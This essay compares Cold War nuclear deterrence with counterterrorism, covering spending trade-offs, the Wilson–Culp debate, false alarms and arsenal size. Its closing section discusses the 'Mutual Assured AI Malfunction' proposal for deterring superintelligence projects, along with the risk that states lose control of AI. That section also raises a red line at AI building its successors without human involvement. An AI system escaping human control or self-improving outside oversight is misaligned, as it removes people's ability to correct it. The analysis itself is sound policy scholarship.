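The next dollar of security spending may prevent more harm if it goes to the smaller danger, because measures differ in cost as well as in effect. Suppose one danger has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a $50 million measure would reduce that loss by 20 percent, preventing $4 of harm per dollar spent. A second danger has an expected loss of $100 billion a year, but the best available measure costs $2 billion and would reduce the loss by only 1 percent, preventing 50 cents of harm per dollar. The government should pay for the first measure and not the second, even though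 the second danger's expected loss is a hundred times larger.

Each additional dollar spent on security usually achieves less than the one before, because governments tend to adopt cheap and effective measures first. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which having people report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60 percent, while costly bag searches at entrances reduced it by 15 percent. They found that reinforced cockpit doors were worth their cost but air marshals were not. Protecting an ordinary office building would be worthwhile only if a large attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it is.

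Measures against catastrophes also have diminishing returns. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the risk of existential catastrophe 1 percent. Safer laboratory research might halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new diseases might halve the second. Whichever measure comes first reduces the risk by half a percentage point, but the other then reduces it by only a quarter of a point. A country that spends little on a danger therefore has more cheap measures left to try.

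Spending on one danger can also take resources away from others. The FBI moved about 2,000 agents to counterterrorism after September 2001, and Mueller and Stewart report that its public corruption cases fell from 2,491 in 2000 to 1,438 in 2004. Some of those agents might have prevented more harm if they had stayed in their old jobs.

Securing nuclear material does well on this test because it reduces several risks at once. It makes a terrorist bomb less likely, which lowers the chance that an explosion of unknown origin starts a war, and it can keep material from governments that want a weapon. If a bomb in Manhattan would cost $5 trillion, the $2.4 billion non-proliferation budget would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1 in 2,100, without counting any other benefit. Pandemic defences have a similar advantage, since the same vaccines and monitoring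 can help whether a disease comes from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack.

More money may not buy more safety, even against nuclear threats. Russia ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States at the end of 2014, and a larger American budget cannot improve security at sites that Americans may not enter. Many measures that might prevent a nuclear war, such as arms control talks or a promise not to interfere with a rival's command systems, cost little but require an agreement. A government could therefore treat nuclear war as its most important danger and still spend more on stopping terrorists.

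## Where analogies between the Cold War and terrorism fail

Writers on terrorism often compare it to the Cold War, the best-known case of countries living for decades with a danger they could not remove. Some treat the success of nuclear deterrence as a standard that counterterrorism fails to meet. Others describe terrorism as the successor to the Soviet threat, or call nuclear weapons relics because they cannot frighten terrorists. Since 2025, researchers have also drawn on both cases in proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence. All of these comparisons depend on disputed claims about the Cold War.

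### Whether deterrence worked in the Cold War

Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, gives the usual view in *Deterrence Today* (2007). He calls Cold War nuclear deterrence a success and asks how governments can adapt it to harder cases such as al-Qaida. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States or its NATO allies, while terrorists have attacked both. Writers who call terrorists irrational, suicidal or impossible to find are usually comparing them with the Soviet record.

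Ward Wilson, in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), argues that the record of nuclear deterrence is much weaker than it looks. It relies on the fear of losing cities, but Wilson finds almost no case in which the destruction of a city made a country surrender. Genghis Khan razed several cities of the Central Asian empire of Khwarazm in 1220, and others were still resisting three years later. In 1945 American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities with conventional and fire bombs, and Japan's leaders barely mentioned it in their discussions. Wilson sides with historians who think Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union declared war on it, not because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If leaders care so little about losing cities, he sees no reason to expect threats against cities to deter them much.

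Wilson also compares nuclear attacks with terrorism. The political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 terrorist groups and found that they achieved their policy goals only 7 percent of the time, and that groups that mainly attacked civilians never did. He thinks this is because people under attack conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever it demands. Wilson expects a country that lost a city to a nuclear weapon to draw the same conclusion and fight to the death.

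Wilson's clearest examples of deterrence failing are two wars in which countries without nuclear weapons attacked countries that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Wilson concedes that deterrence has never clearly failed to prevent a nuclear attack, but he thinks the absence of an attack is little evidence that deterrence prevented one. He notes that the major powers of the early 1920s could have used chemical weapons against one another's cities, yet nobody says that chemical deterrence kept the peace.

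Derrin Culp (2012), in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, replies that Wilson confuses the decision to surrender with the decision to go to war. A government that has lost a city in wartime must decide whether to surrender, often after years of fighting have changed its aims, but one that is only considering war can keep its cities by doing nothing. Evidence about surrender is therefore weak evidence about deterrence. The comparison with terrorism has a similar flaw, because terrorists kill people to make a government change its policy, while a government that relies on deterrence threatens to kill people only if the other side attacks.

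Culp also questions the two cases Wilson cites as failures of deterrence, arguing that Wilson faults it for not doing something it isn't meant to do. Argentina had no reason to expect a nuclear response over a few remote islands. Egypt and Syria may have kept their aims limited in 1973 because they feared what Israel would do if its survival were at stake. If so, deterrence partly worked, though there is little evidence for this.

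Wilson and Culp disagree most about what would count as proof. Wilson wants evidence that an opponent had fully decided to attack and then held back because of the threat. Culp answers that leaders consider retaliation while deciding whether to attack, so successful deterrence would rarely leave such evidence. He would accept signs that the threat had made an attack less attractive. The political scientist Christoph Bluth offers evidence of this kind, arguing that nuclear weapons helped persuade Soviet leaders to drop the doctrine that war with capitalist states was inevitable.

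Culp makes the stronger argument about surrender, but he accepts that nobody can prove deterrence prevented a war. The Cold War is therefore a poor standard for judging counterterrorism, because analysts can count terrorist attacks but can only guess how many nuclear wars would have happened without deterrence.

### Near misses and the risk over a century

Wilson and Culp mostly discuss deliberate attacks. A nuclear war could also begin because someone wrongly believed that it had already begun.

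On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

A Soviet satellite system made a similar mistake on 26 September 1983, when it reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

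It is hard to say how close either incident came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Fear of nuclear war may even have helped, since people who know what a mistaken launch would do have a strong reason to check. But deterrence cannot prevent a false alarm. A leader who believes that missiles are on the way has little to gain by holding back, and may have only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

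Even a small yearly risk of failure becomes large over time. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance of at least one failure in n years is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Yearly chance of failure | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

The record so far cannot show which row is right. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. The chance of that would have been about 46 percent if the yearly risk had been 1 percent, and about 93 percent if it had been 0.1 percent. The record is good evidence against a yearly risk above about 4 percent, but it fits either of these lower figures reasonably well.

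The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. This is certainly wrong, because the risk rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, and governments can reduce it. If the risk began at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 18 percent. A steady fall in the risk therefore matters more than a good record over any particular period.

A failure rate that is tolerable for terrorism can be intolerable for nuclear war. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 3,000 people. The expected loss is 30 deaths a year, and the country can survive the attack and correct the weakness that allowed it. Now suppose there is the same yearly chance of a war that kills 360 million people, the direct toll in the largest war Xia and colleagues modelled. The expected loss is 3.6 million deaths a year, and the war might leave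 no working government to correct the failure.

Counterterrorism can fail more often than nuclear deterrence and still be good enough. American authorities stopped 78 percent of the Islamist plots in Mueller and Stewart's count, and few people would call that record a disaster. Culp names four crises in which American leaders saw a much higher risk of nuclear conflict: Suez in 1956, Berlin in 1959, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973. If nuclear deterrence had had the same 78 percent success rate, the chance of a nuclear war in at least one of those crises would have been nearly two in three.

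### Whether terrorism replaced the Soviet threat

After September 2001, many Americans came to see terrorism as the new Soviet Union, a worldwide enemy that would threaten the country for decades. Mueller (2015), in *The Dangers of Alarmism*, accepts part of the comparison, but only because he thinks the United States exaggerated both dangers. In his view, it inferred from the Soviet Union's ability to do enormous harm that the Soviets wanted to, and later inferred from terrorists' desire to do such harm that they could.

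Mueller's main Cold War example is the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950. President Harry Truman was certain that failing to respond would lead to a third world war, and many American commanders thought the invasion was a diversion before a Soviet attack on Europe. The American defence budget quadrupled. Mueller thinks the invasion was a single opportunistic venture. He quotes Jervis's observation that Soviet archives have so far revealed no serious plans for unprovoked aggression against Western Europe. By his figures, the United States spent between $5.5 trillion and $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them, mainly to deter an attack nobody intended.

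The search for enemies at home followed the same pattern. The FBI opened 65,000 new files in its hunt for American Communists in 1972, long after the press had lost interest in them. After 2001, officials compiled a daily list of possible terrorist plots, called the Threat Matrix. One entry described a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States unless it paid blackmail. The source was an email that demanded an absurdly large sum and ended with a cackle. The FBI traced the sender, and the Philippine police visited his parents.

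Officials kept such entries because nobody wanted to be the person who had removed the wrong one. Mueller adds that few of them considered a simpler explanation for the lack of attacks, that there were hardly any terrorists in the country. When someone asked David Cohen, who ran intelligence for the New York police, how he knew his programmes worked, he replied, "They haven't attacked us." This is the same reasoning as in Wilson's garlic example, but here it can be at least partly tested, because terrorists also rarely attacked the many places that nobody guarded.

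Mueller is persuasive about terrorists' capabilities but less so about the Soviet Union, whose weapons could have destroyed the United States whatever Moscow intended. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that an attack on American nuclear forces and cities would kill 95 to 100 million people, nearly half the population. A congressional study in 1979 estimated that a large attack would kill between 20 and 165 million. Al-Qaida never had a comparable capability, even by the most alarming estimates.

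A government that already has a nuclear arsenal can decide to use it much faster than a terrorist group could build one. If there was only a one in a thousand chance each year that the Soviet Union would launch an attack that killed 100 million Americans, the expected loss was 100,000 deaths a year, more than 30 times the toll of the September 2001 attacks. False alarms also made the weapons dangerous even when neither side wanted a war.

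The lack of Soviet plans for aggression is also weaker evidence than it seems. If Culp is right that leaders consider retaliation before they decide anything, Soviet leaders who were deterred early would have had no reason to draw up such plans. The archives are therefore about as consistent with early deterrence as with Mueller's explanation.

Mueller could fairly answer that much of the American build-up increased the danger. Planning for a Soviet surprise attack led the United States to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, which made false alarms more dangerous. The destructive power of Soviet weapons justified hotlines, reliable warning systems and forces that could survive a first strike, but not every weapon the United States bought.

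Fear of terrorism may also last longer than fear of Communism did. In polls, the share of Americans who thought domestic Communists were a great danger did not fall in the ten years after 1954, but the worry died out when the Soviet Union collapsed. Terrorism has no government whose fall would mark the end of the threat.

### Whether terrorism makes nuclear weapons obsolete

Some supporters of a small American nuclear arsenal, a policy known as minimum deterrence, have used terrorism to make their case. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), in *Minimum Deterrence*, a critique from about 2014 that the Pentagon has released, sets out their argument in four steps:

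1. Nuclear terrorism is the greatest threat to the United States.
2. American nuclear weapons do nothing to counter it.
3. A smaller American arsenal would make nuclear terrorism less likely.
4. The United States can therefore make deep cuts.

The argument had prominent supporters. A group led by General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, wrote in a 2012 study that the risk of nuclear confrontation with Russia or China "belongs to the past, not the future". James Doyle, a former analyst at the Los Alamos laboratory, pointed out that al-Qaida had attacked several countries that had nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Ivo Daalder and Jan Lodal argued that the more nuclear weapons there are, the more likely terrorists are to get one.

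NIPP objects that even if nuclear terrorism were the greatest threat, it would not follow that the United States can give up most of its nuclear weapons. Tanks and aircraft carriers are also of little use against a terrorist with a nuclear bomb, but nobody concludes that the United States can give up most of those, because it has other enemies. NIPP adds that American nuclear weapons may help against terrorism indirectly by deterring governments from supplying a bomb. Lieber and Press's work on attribution supports this, though it does not show that such deterrence requires a large arsenal.

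NIPP disputes the claim that nuclear terrorism is the greatest threat. It defines risk as probability multiplied by consequences, and probability as intent multiplied by capability. A group with no nuclear weapon has no capability, so NIPP sets the present probability at zero. NIPP thinks nobody could calculate the chance of an attack by a group that did get a weapon, or by a state. The consequences are easier to compare. The studies it cites estimate 45,000 to 500,000 deaths from one terrorist bomb in an American city and 2 to 165 million from an attack by a state. A single large Chinese warhead exploding over New York could kill 2.9 to 5 million people.

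Setting the probability at zero is a mistake, because policymakers need to know the chance that a group will get a weapon in the future. If both probabilities are unknown, we cannot use the formula to tell which risk is greater, but we can calculate how much more likely a terrorist attack would have to be for the two risks to be equal. With the highest estimate for terrorism (500,000 deaths) and the lowest for a state (2 million), it would have to be four times as likely. With the lowest estimate for terrorism (45,000) and the highest for a state (165 million), it would have to be about 3,700 times as likely. Someone who accepts Allison's fears could still rank terrorism first if the required ratio is four, but not if it is 3,700.

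Later events have weakened Cartwright's claim about Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has expired. NIPP was right to warn that the danger had not ended with the Cold War.

But this does not show how many weapons the United States needs. Wilson, who doubts most claims for deterrence, thinks that if nuclear weapons have any use, it is to prevent nuclear attack, and that small forces able to survive a first strike would be enough. McNamara calculated in the 1960s that 400 weapons could destroy half of Soviet industry, and one study that NIPP cites suggests that a credible threat to ten cities could keep relations between Russia and the United States stable. NIPP would reply that future enemies may be harder to deter, and that a president will want more options than destroying cities.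 Which side is right depends on how states behave in a crisis, and al-Qaida's indifference to the American arsenal is not evidence about that.

Cutting the American arsenal would also do less to prevent theft than it might seem to. Analysts worry most about Pakistani weapons and poorly guarded uranium, which American cuts would not secure. Dismantling a warhead leaves fissile material that someone must guard. The better argument for a smaller arsenal is that if deterrence failed, fewer warheads on cities would kill fewer people and produce less soot.

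NIPP and Mueller agree that officials have overrated nuclear terrorism, but they disagree about nearly everything else, including what policy should follow. NIPP concludes that the United States should keep a large arsenal to deter states, while Mueller thinks much of the arsenal was a waste of money.

### Applying both models to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one policy for rival states and another for terrorists. Its subject is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI. Hendrycks et al. expect rivals to prevent either outcome by sabotaging the state's AI projects, starting with spying and cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction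 (MAIM), by analogy with MAD.

The threat of sabotage is meant to influence states' choices, but terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what terrorists can do. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would protect trained models from theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with biological weapons and other attacks.

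This division makes sense because states have data centres that rivals can find and damage, and most terrorist groups do not. The comparison with MAD is weaker. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line and is likely to bring retaliation. But AI progress is gradual, so it is hard to say when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that states can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

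Researchers at RAND object that a state whose AI project is sabotaged would lose the project, roughly what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. In Snyder's terms, MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment. It lowers the chance that a project succeeds but adds little further loss, so a state may keep trying unless it expects to gain something by holding back, such as a guarantee that its rivals will hold back too.

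Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They propose a red line at AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. They also argue that limits can be vague, because the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But nobody knows whether any rival wanted to, so this example has the same weakness that Wilson found in Cold War deterrence.

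Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to build superintelligence, and that MAIM would make the race less volatile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation, but warns that the threat of sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Better chips and algorithms would also probably make this deterrent temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja intend it to last only some years, until states can verify one another's restraint.

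The two halves of the strategy can also conflict. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out rival states. Cold War governments could leave their cities exposed to enemy missiles while guarding their warheads against thieves, but with AI, the same data centre has to be vulnerable to states and secure against terrorists. Stolen models are harder to contain than stolen uranium, since a thief can copy them without limit.

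In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead, and multiplies three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

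Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite a much stricter standard for risks of this size. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the maximum acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because calculations showed a lower risk.
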